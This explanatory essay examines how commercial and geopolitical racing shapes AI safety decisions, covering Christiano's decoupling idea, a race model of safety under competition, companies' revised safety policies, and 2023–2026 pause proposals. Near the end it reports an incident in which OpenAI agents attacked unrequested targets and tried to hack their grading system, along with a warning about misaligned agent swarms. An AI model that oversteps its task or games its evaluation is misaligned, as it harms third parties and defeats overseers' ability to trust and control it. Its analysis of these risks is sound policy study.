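# Separating AI safety deliberation from commercial and geopolitical competition: who gains and who loses

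## What does it mean to separate deliberation about AI safety from competition?

Separating deliberation about AI safety from competition means deciding how safe an AI system must be without letting the answer depend on who is ahead in building such systems. The two are hard to separate today because the companies that develop the most capable AI models also make most of the decisions about how to test and restrain them, and they do so while racing one another. Governments that might overrule them are racing too, since they see AI as a source of economic and military strength. Some reformers want to stop or slow the race for a time. Others want to give safety decisions to an organisation outside the race, or to protect the people who make those decisions while it continues. All of these proposals would shift power, and much of the argument over them is about who would gain it and who would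 lose it.

The terms come from Paul Christiano's 2021 essay "Decoupling deliberation from competition". Christiano researches AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want. Daniel Filan (2021) interviewed him that December and introduced him as a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who had previously run the language model alignment team at OpenAI.

Christiano uses "deliberation" to mean thinking about what we want, learning about the world and from one another, settling disagreements, and finding better ways to do all this. He uses "competition" to mean making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns, buying advertisements to persuade people, and fighting wars.

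Christiano worried that competition changes the people and communities who compete. It pushes them to become whatever can win a fight, to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first, and to adopt the ideologies that spread best. Deliberation pushes them to become who they want to be, to delegate only once they trust an AI's judgement above their own, and to hold views they really believe. The bad outcome can happen without anyone intending it. If a community that thinks slowly about what to delegate keeps losing ground to a hastier neighbour, after some decades the neighbour's habits will have shaped most of what happens. Christiano expected competition to speed up and grow more complex over the next hundred years, especially once AI systems compete on people's behalf, and feared this would derail deliberation.

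### Alice and Bob

Christiano explains the remedies using two imaginary rivals, Alice and Bob, who want different things.

Alice and Bob could pause, agreeing to stop fighting until they have worked out what they want and settled their differences. Christiano calls this a tall order because they would have to stop any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage, as well as the fighting. He does not dismiss the idea, but he thinks it is uncertain and distant enough that people probably need a stopgap.

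Alice and Bob could instead compete now and deliberate after the competition ends, or leave the deliberation to their descendants. This requires no special technology, and people can do it to some extent without AI. But years of struggle will change Alice and Bob, and so will influence whatever they conclude.

Alice and Bob could instead delegate the competing to AI systems, which would make money, fight wars if necessary, and keep their owners safe while the two of them think. Once Alice and Bob have a clearer sense of what they want, they would tell their AI systems how to use the influence the systems have gathered. Eventually the AI systems would be so much better at competing that human effort would add almost nothing, so Alice would give up very little by staying out of it. When Christiano wrote the essay, he imagined people thinking for ten years or more under this arrangement, perhaps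 for a generation. He conceded that this might not be realistic when a commenter pressed him.

Delegation is the most attractive of the arrangements, but it also rests on the most doubtful premise. It works only if Alice's AI is trustworthy, competent enough to shield her from the fallout, and able to keep up with rivals that don't answer to a slow human. Christiano had set out the last condition in an earlier post, *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a matching strategy that captures about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can use for whatever ends they later choose. Wei Dai, a regular critic of Christiano's proposals, objected in the comments that human users make mistakes about how to reach their own goals, and that an AI that respects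 those mistakes will do much worse than it could, particularly with unaligned AI systems around to exploit them. Christiano himself raised a related worry, that people may hand what they own to an unaligned AI because it seems sensible at the time.

Christiano treats the pause as a special case of decoupling. Decoupling requires that Alice and Bob's conclusion be the same whichever of them is winning, but it doesn't dictate whether they pause the competition or carry on. One way to meet this requirement is to finish deliberating before the competition starts, because the conclusion then can't depend on who is winning. Real pauses meet it less well because they begin in the middle of a race, when somebody is already ahead and brings that advantage into the deliberation.

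Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its owners did not intend, would tie deliberation to competition. In Christiano's worst case, Alice's best way to compete is to build and empower AI systems whose own goal is to compete, and in the long run they compete with her as well. People then have little control over how their society's values change, and end up serving whatever goals the most capable AI systems tend to have. This is why he describes alignment as one step towards decoupling the two. He wants humanity to decide what to do, given its uncertainty and disagreement, without the answer depending on which AI design makes the most money.

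### Why some people would lose by it

Christiano thinks decoupling is broadly desirable, but he expects any way of carrying it out to benefit some people at others' expense. He says he never expects it to be "a politically clean project".

His first reason is that many pauses would greatly change the balance of power, for instance by lowering the value of AI or of military capabilities. A halt to AI hurts those whose strength lies in AI and helps those whose strength lies elsewhere. This creates conflict between people who want a pause and people who would rather keep competing behind some kind of shield, and also among the advocates of different shields.

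Some people benefit when deliberation is not separated from competition. Unchecked competition tends to push values in a predictable direction. Christiano's example is someone who wants something to spread from Earth throughout the universe and doesn't much mind what. Competition favours whatever spreads, so such a person has no reason to want deliberation kept apart from it.

Persuasion gives him the most trouble, because it belongs to both activities. Alice and Bob cannot settle their differences without talking, and each may learn something from the other's best arguments. But the same conversation lets each of them filter the facts, mislead, and play on the other's fears. Many ways of protecting deliberation would therefore restrict some kinds of persuasion, such as buying advertisements or shouting people down. The restrictions would hurt people with a lot of money to spend and people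 whose positions sound best in a shouting match. Those people can see this coming, and Christiano expects that they may use their advantages while they still have them, to stop the decoupling from happening. He admits that he has no clean answer. (How much such spending in fact changes policy is a separate matter, with its own evidence.)

The difficulty showed up in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on AI firms to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed with him, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported. Within a week, an investigation by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), attributed the calls to a wish to keep market dominance. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) had already observed that an earlier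 Anthropic paper on pausing came out days after the company reportedly filed to sell shares to the public. Neither observation shows that the safety argument is wrong, or even insincere. But because a self-serving warning can use the same words as a sincere one, listeners have reason to discount any warning from a speaker who is also a competitor.

### From humanity's values to safety rules

Christiano was writing about how humanity can work out its values over generations without a struggle for power deciding them. The 2026 proposals apply his idea to the narrower question of how carefully to build AI. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, argues that without a global coordination mechanism, companies and governments will have to make difficult safety decisions "under competitive and geopolitical pressures". A single company could pause immediately, but that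 would mostly change who is in the lead. It would not create the "wider deliberative process" that Anthropic considers missing.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a similar case in July 2026 when they signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They said that society may need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing, which means slowing the most capable AI without necessarily stopping it. They did not ask for a slowdown now.

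Narrowing the question to AI safety changes which of Alice and Bob's arrangements are useful. Delegating to trustworthy AI doesn't help people who are still debating how to make AI trustworthy. Waiting until the competition is over helps little, because by then somebody will already have built the systems whose safety was in question. The remaining options are a pause, the milder option of pacing, and a substitute that Christiano did not discuss, in which human institutions shield deliberation from competition as he hoped AI would. A coordination body, through which competitors or governments set or check shared safety rules, could make decisions with some separation from the competition. So could outside assessors with lasting access to a company and no stake in its sales.

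The narrow question is easier in one respect, because two parties can agree on what tests a model must pass without agreeing on what kind of future they want. But narrowing the question doesn't reduce the power at stake, since a rule about testing may determine who gets to sell the next model.

### Influence, and who has it

Influence here means a party's share of control over later decisions. A party gains or loses influence relative to the share it would have held had the race continued, not relative to its share today. Suppose a company has a tenth of the control now and would have three tenths if racing continued. If a pause leaves it with two tenths, it has lost influence, even though its share has grown. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can measure control this exactly. Since a race that did not happen can't be observed, every claim about who gained from a slowdown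 is partly a guess about what would otherwise have occurred.

If influence is measured in shares, Christiano's general claim is almost a matter of arithmetic, because one party's share can rise only if someone else's falls. The exception is a future in which misaligned AI takes a share, since preventing that could leave every human party with more control than the race would have given it. A party may also accept a smaller share because it thinks the world will be safer, so losing influence doesn't necessarily leave it worse off. Anthropic's stated position reflects both safety and influence. It expects that it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, a condition that would largely protect its place among them.

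The companies differ first in how advanced their models are. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build models at or near the highest level of capability. Other firms are trying to catch up, and the leader's lead is usually measured in months. People disagree about whether a slowdown would preserve that lead or use it up. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported critics' fear that a slowdown would consolidate the frontier companies' power just as others were closing in.

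Open-weight developers are on both sides of this division. They publish the trained parameters of their models so that anyone can download and run them. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap on its capability index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open-weight developers have their own reason to follow the safety debate. Nobody can recall a model once others have copied it, so a rule requiring continuing control over a model would burden them most. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison described rival open letters, one on open weights and one on pacing. He also quoted Anthropic as saying it had never advocated banning open-weight models.

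Chip makers don't build frontier models, but those models depend on their chips. Anthropic lists the pace of chip fabrication among the things that might limit AI progress. Restricting the chip supply is therefore an obvious way to limit progress deliberately, and chip makers have a direct interest in whether anyone does so.

Among states, the United States and China matter most, and each judges a slowdown largely by how it would benefit the other. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reported US House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China. The Chinese experts in the same article saw little difference between Americans who wanted to slow down and those who did not, because they thought both camps meant to contain China. Other states tend to appear in these discussions as followers. In remarks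 collected by Mowshowitz, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that the US and China would be enough to begin with, and that a commitment by those two would obviously sway other countries. If he is right, the rest of the world would live under rules it had little part in making.

Value groups are people who share a view of what the future should contain, whatever their firm or country. Christiano cared about them most, but they are the hardest party to see because they have no headquarters and seldom negotiate as a group. Two OpenAI employees who signed the pacing letter show that people at the same company can belong to different value groups. One, who posts as viemccoy, opposes stopping and looks forward to a galaxy that humans share with a "pantheon" of superintelligent AIs. The other, Micah Carroll, wrote that people may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an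 indefinite ban on AI development. Although both asked for the same tools, an indefinite ban would defeat viemccoy's hopes, whatever it did to OpenAI's market share.

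## Why does competition lead developers to take less care?

Testing and securing an AI model takes staff, computing power and time that a developer could have spent making the model more capable. Any developer has to weigh this lost progress against the danger of taking less care, but one with rivals also has to worry that somebody less careful will finish first. It may then drop precautions it thinks worthwhile, and its rivals may do the same for the same reason. They can all end up taking more risk without any of them gaining on the others.

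*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this reasoning into a mathematical model. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and it shows exactly how careful the leader of a race can be and still win.

### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

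A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". At zero enmity, a team doesn't mind who wins, while at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues note that a team could prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but they leave such teams out.

A company that would go bankrupt if its competitor won has high enmity in this sense, even if the two companies' employees get along well.

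### How careful can the leader be?

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ (delta). The leader wants to be as safe as possible, because its chance of success equals its level of safety, s. The runner-up limits how safe the leader can be, because it can overtake by taking fewer precautions.

To draw level, the runner-up has to choose a safety level of s − Δ, and to win it has to go a hair below that. Its AI would then succeed with probability of about s − Δ, so this is what overtaking is worth. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − e. Staying behind is therefore worth s(1 − e). The runner-up is indifferent between the two when:

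s − Δ = s(1 − e)

The right-hand side is s − se. Taking s from both sides leaves Δ = se, and so:

s = Δ/e

The leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader whose lead is larger than the enmity takes every precaution. If the leader tried to be safer than Δ/e, the runner-up would gain by overtaking, and the leader would have to cut its precautions to stay in front. If the leader were less safe, it would be taking unnecessary risks, because the runner-up would already prefer to stay behind.

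Armstrong and colleagues give the same result, which can be checked against their formula for the overall risk. They draw each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is µ/(n + 1). Dividing this gap by e gives the winner's average safety, as long as µ is smaller than e, so that no leader reaches complete safety. The paper's probability of disaster in this case is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), which equals one minus that average safety.

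With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. The runner-up could overtake by dropping its own safety to 0.1, which would be worth 0.1 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so it gains nothing by overtaking. Halving the lead to 0.05 lowers the leader's safety to 0.1, while halving the enmity to 0.25 instead raises it to 0.4.

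A measure that narrows the gap between developers can make the race more dangerous when it resumes. If a pause held back the leader while the runner-up closed half the gap, the leader's safety would halve. Whether a real slowdown would narrow the gap depends on its rules. Sharing the winnings makes the race less dangerous, because a developer that can expect part of the profits even if it loses, or a say in how the winner uses its AI, has less reason to take risks to overtake the leader.

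Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Sharing technology has mixed effects in their model, because it may also shrink the lead. If it halved both the lead and the enmity, the leader's safety would stay at 0.2.

These numbers can't be converted into months, because the race model measures a lead by how much safety a team could add before losing it, and nobody has measured the enmity between AI companies. The model also fixes how much each unit of safety slows a team, whereas a pause might give researchers time to develop precautions that slow it less. If each unit of safety slowed a team half as much, the same algebra would give a safety level of twice Δ/e, enough to make up for a halved lead.

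### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also consider races in which each team knows only its own capability, and races in which no team knows even its own. They thought the last case was close to AI research at the time, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

The table shows the chance of disaster from their formulas when enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2.

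| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about the field. A team in that position expects each precaution it drops to improve its chance of winning only slightly. A team that knows a rival is just behind has to skip enough precautions to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". The order of the other two cases, private and public knowledge, can change. Public knowledge can be safer when enmity between teams is low and capability matters little.

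Extra teams usually increase the danger, partly because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take risks, and a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win.

The information result complicates efforts to slow the race, because rivals would have to check on one another to keep an agreement, and checking may reveal how close they are.

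### Models that change the conclusions

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) reached a less pessimistic view of information in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They studied states racing to adopt a dangerous military technology, and varied how "decisive" the race was, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. The race in the earlier model is as decisive as possible, because the team with the higher score always wins, however narrow the margin.

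When a small lead no longer guarantees victory, states that learn about a rival may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, Emery-Xu and colleagues found public information less risky than private information, except in highly decisive races. The journal version of their paper also cites earlier research in which a state that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability and too little in safety. Inspecting the rival could correct that overestimate.

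How much this should reassure AI developers depends on how decisive their race is, which people disagree about. People should still worry about the curse of information if they expect the first company with self-improving AI to leave all the others behind, but they have less reason to if they expect several companies to share the market.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a laggard state will deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, the runner-up never wins when capabilities are public, so all the danger comes from the leader. Stafford and colleagues found that a laggard holds back until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. This is a second reason to be wary of closing the gap, since catching up removes the laggard's restraint. But a capable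 and bitterly hostile laggard may not wait, so a large lead offers less protection against it.

The size of a lead can also determine whether a deal prevents a race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a particular kind of technology. The deal needs no outside enforcer, but when the rewards for coming first are high, it prevents a race only if the gap is neither too wide nor too narrow. In the 2013 model, a longer lead never makes the race less safe, so the two models differ on how large a lead policymakers should want.

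### What developers have done with their promises

Anthropic's safety commitments now resemble the race model quite closely. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and it committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that drops the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged this as its biggest change.

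In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it withdrew the promise because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

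The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix describes when Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all its research scientists and engineers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed those measures, delaying if it has to.

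In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when it is level with careless rivals, the situation in which the race model predicts that developers take the least care. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to do so.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the rewrite other than competition. It said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to build some of the higher safeguards alone. On the last point, it cited the research organisation RAND, which had described its strictest standard for protecting a model's parameters as "currently not possible". But a developer with no rivals could have waited until the safeguard existed, so even this reason partly depends on competition.

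The old promise was also weaker than it looked. As Williams and Freund explain, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version broadened the exception, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The company now starts from a lower standard than it did under that policy, and will raise it if other developers are careful or if it has a clear lead.

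Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They concluded that it was better to admit the constraint than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow, and noted that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped giving any weight to such promises from AI companies. This loss of trust affects the race because a company that doesn't believe its rivals' promises has no reason to slow down in return for them.

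OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes some of the company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when the current version of the framework came out.

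The last condition limits how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards. If two companies each promised to stay more protective than the other, they could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. The more careful company could lower its safeguards only to just above its rival's level, and the rival could then not lower its own at all. A third company without such a promise could still lead both to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

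*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Iowa Public Radio, July 2026) described an outside review that found the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Companies might do this for reasons other than competition, such as new evidence that a precaution was useless. The documents from Anthropic and OpenAI are better evidence for the effect of competition, because they cite rivals' behaviour as a reason for doing less.

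### Slowing down alone

Both companies have nevertheless slowed their own work without waiting for others. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer on the latest models it meant to deploy. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays", and it estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

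OpenAI acted after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after early signs that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. The race model includes only one possible disaster, which comes at the end and is equally bad for everyone. Real accidents also happen along the way, and they particularly harm the company responsible. The race model leaves out this reason for developers to take care.

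Anthropic's delay in November 2026 is harder to explain with the race model. The company put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quoted him as calling this "very substantial" in a race where the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees away from the teams that build its models. The race model could account for some of this if Anthropic believed it was ahead, since a leader can give up part of its lead to take more care, but it would not explain a company choosing to fall behind.

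### Safety also sells

The race model assumes that precautions only slow a developer down. Many people in the industry dispute this, because customers and investors may prefer a company they trust. Anthropic has long argued for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer. If this preference made up for half the slowdown from precautions, the leader in the example above would choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. If it made up for all of the slowdown, the leader would have no reason to cut precautions.

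Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since done so. California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks in writing their own rules. Companies clearly felt some pressure to match one another's published commitments. But publishing a framework costs much less than delaying a model, and OpenAI's framework includes the clause about careless rivals.

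Investors may also have supported Anthropic's delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. However, this was one morning's movement in a stock that had begun trading that month, and it followed a weekend of rumours, which Anthropic did not confirm, that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Investors may have been buying because of the rumoured capability, the caution, or something else.

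Customers are most likely to pay for the kinds of safety they can observe, such as whether a model leaks their data or deletes their files. They can't easily tell whether one developer is less likely than another to cause a catastrophe, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought the product. Anthropic's experience is consistent with this. In May 2025 it introduced safeguards that included filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. It described their cost as reasonable, and it still commits to maintaining them whatever its rivals do. Security strong enough to stop state-backed attackers from stealing a model would be much harder to achieve, and Anthropic now lists it as a recommendation for the whole industry.

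## What slowdowns and pauses have been proposed, and who has backed them?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed their own work, but nothing obliges them to keep doing so or other developers to follow. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and eventually the companies have proposed slowdowns that would bind several developers at once. Most early proposals were for everyone to stop. By 2026 the leading companies supported slowing down, but they mainly backed proposals that didn't yet settle how fast development could go, when the limits would start or how they would be enforced.

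### Calls to stop, 2023 to 2025

The first widely noticed proposal came in March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. In an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, it asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute said the pause should include all the main developers and be verifiable by outsiders, but it didn't explain how they would verify it. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check.

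More than 30,000 people signed the letter calling for a pause, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading laboratory paused. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that the company wasn't training GPT-5 at the time. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it didn't commit them to any specific action. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

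In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a pause for alignment research, but a weaker one to the letter's other purpose of setting up rules and outside auditing. Those didn't depend on having more capable models to study, and Amodei was still asking for them three years later.

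In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short *Statement on Superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all mental work. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It did not cover work on less capable AI. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. The statement did not explain who would decide that scientists agreed, or how anyone would catch a developer who went ahead in secret.

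In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that banned any training run using more than 10²⁴ computing operations. By common estimates, GPT-4 took about twenty times that much. Members would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and owners of any cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it where inspectors could monitor it.

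A limit on computing power weakens as researchers learn to get the same results with less, so MIRI's coalition would also outlaw research that moved AI towards superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify. The halt would last until AI development could continue without the risk of catastrophe. MIRI's researchers believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but conceded that the political will did not exist. No government has adopted it. It has the most detailed verification plan of these proposals, and it would also take the most away from the companies and countries whose consent it needs.

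### The companies ask for an option

On June 4, 2026, the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published "When AI Builds Itself". "When AI Builds Itself" discusses recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for.

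Anthropic asked for "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", in a sentence quoted by Scientific American, so that society and alignment research could keep up. Headlines made the request sound stronger. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was urging an industrywide pause as it prepared to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion. Anthropic set no date or level of capability for using the option. It would slow down only if there were a way to verify that other developers were doing the same, and no one had one yet.

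The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on July 28. Its signatories wanted an international effort to develop political and technical tools for pacing AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories did not specify who would decide whether one was necessary.

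*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories made that day, records 1,134 people, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI employees therefore made up three-quarters of the signatories, though some worked at smaller developers such as Thinking Machines. About a quarter of all signatories were anonymous.

Many of the letter's signatories were in charge of the work they might have to slow. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the letter had 1,224 signatories by the next day, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it as companies.

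This list was very different from the 2023 one, when most of the well-known signatories had no frontier model to pause. The letter was also much easier for a company to support, because signing it would not put a developer behind its competitors. No developer had to slow down until the tools existed, and perhaps not even then.

### Bernie Sanders and a legal ban

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed that the government halt construction of new data centers. The draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would keep the halt in place until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Building sites are easy to inspect, so the moratorium would be simpler to enforce than a limit on training. But companies could still train better models in their existing data centers.

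Sanders raised the subject again in a letter in August, when OpenAI was already slowing some of its own work. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* reported that he was threatening action in the Senate. On September 3, the day OpenAI released its Astra model, he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

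*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. It defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system would also count if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

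The part about matching human performance goes well beyond what most people mean by superintelligence. Read broadly, it could cover models already on sale, which match people at many kinds of mental work. Much of the bill's effect would depend on how a regulator or court interpreted "broad range".

The pause would cover other advanced AI and last until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. MeriTalk reported that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency. Delay in setting up the agency would prolong the pause, whereas most of these proposals let the race continue during a delay. AI companies would therefore have a reason to want their regulator in place quickly.

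Sanders and Casar also proposed the harshest penalties. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compared to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons, The Daily Wire reported. Because an American law could not stop developers abroad, the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Congress had not passed either of Sanders' bills by early December.

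### Amodei's three steps

Pressure also rose inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the employees' letter, resigned and publicly warned of the threat to humanity. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on September 11 that Altman had told OpenAI's staff he might try to coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival laboratories. OpenAI had meanwhile stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, but only because Astra was using so much computing power.

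Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" the next day, giving two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. The second was the security incident involving Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system grading their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

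He proposed three steps, which companies and governments would not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether it was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this at once, and asked governments to require it of others.
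2. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of this might be illegal for competitors to arrange without government help.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify that those governments were complying.

Only the second and third of these would directly limit speed. Embedded evaluators can tell other companies whether a rival has slowed down as promised, so Amodei considers them the key to verification. But a company could admit evaluators and continue at full speed.

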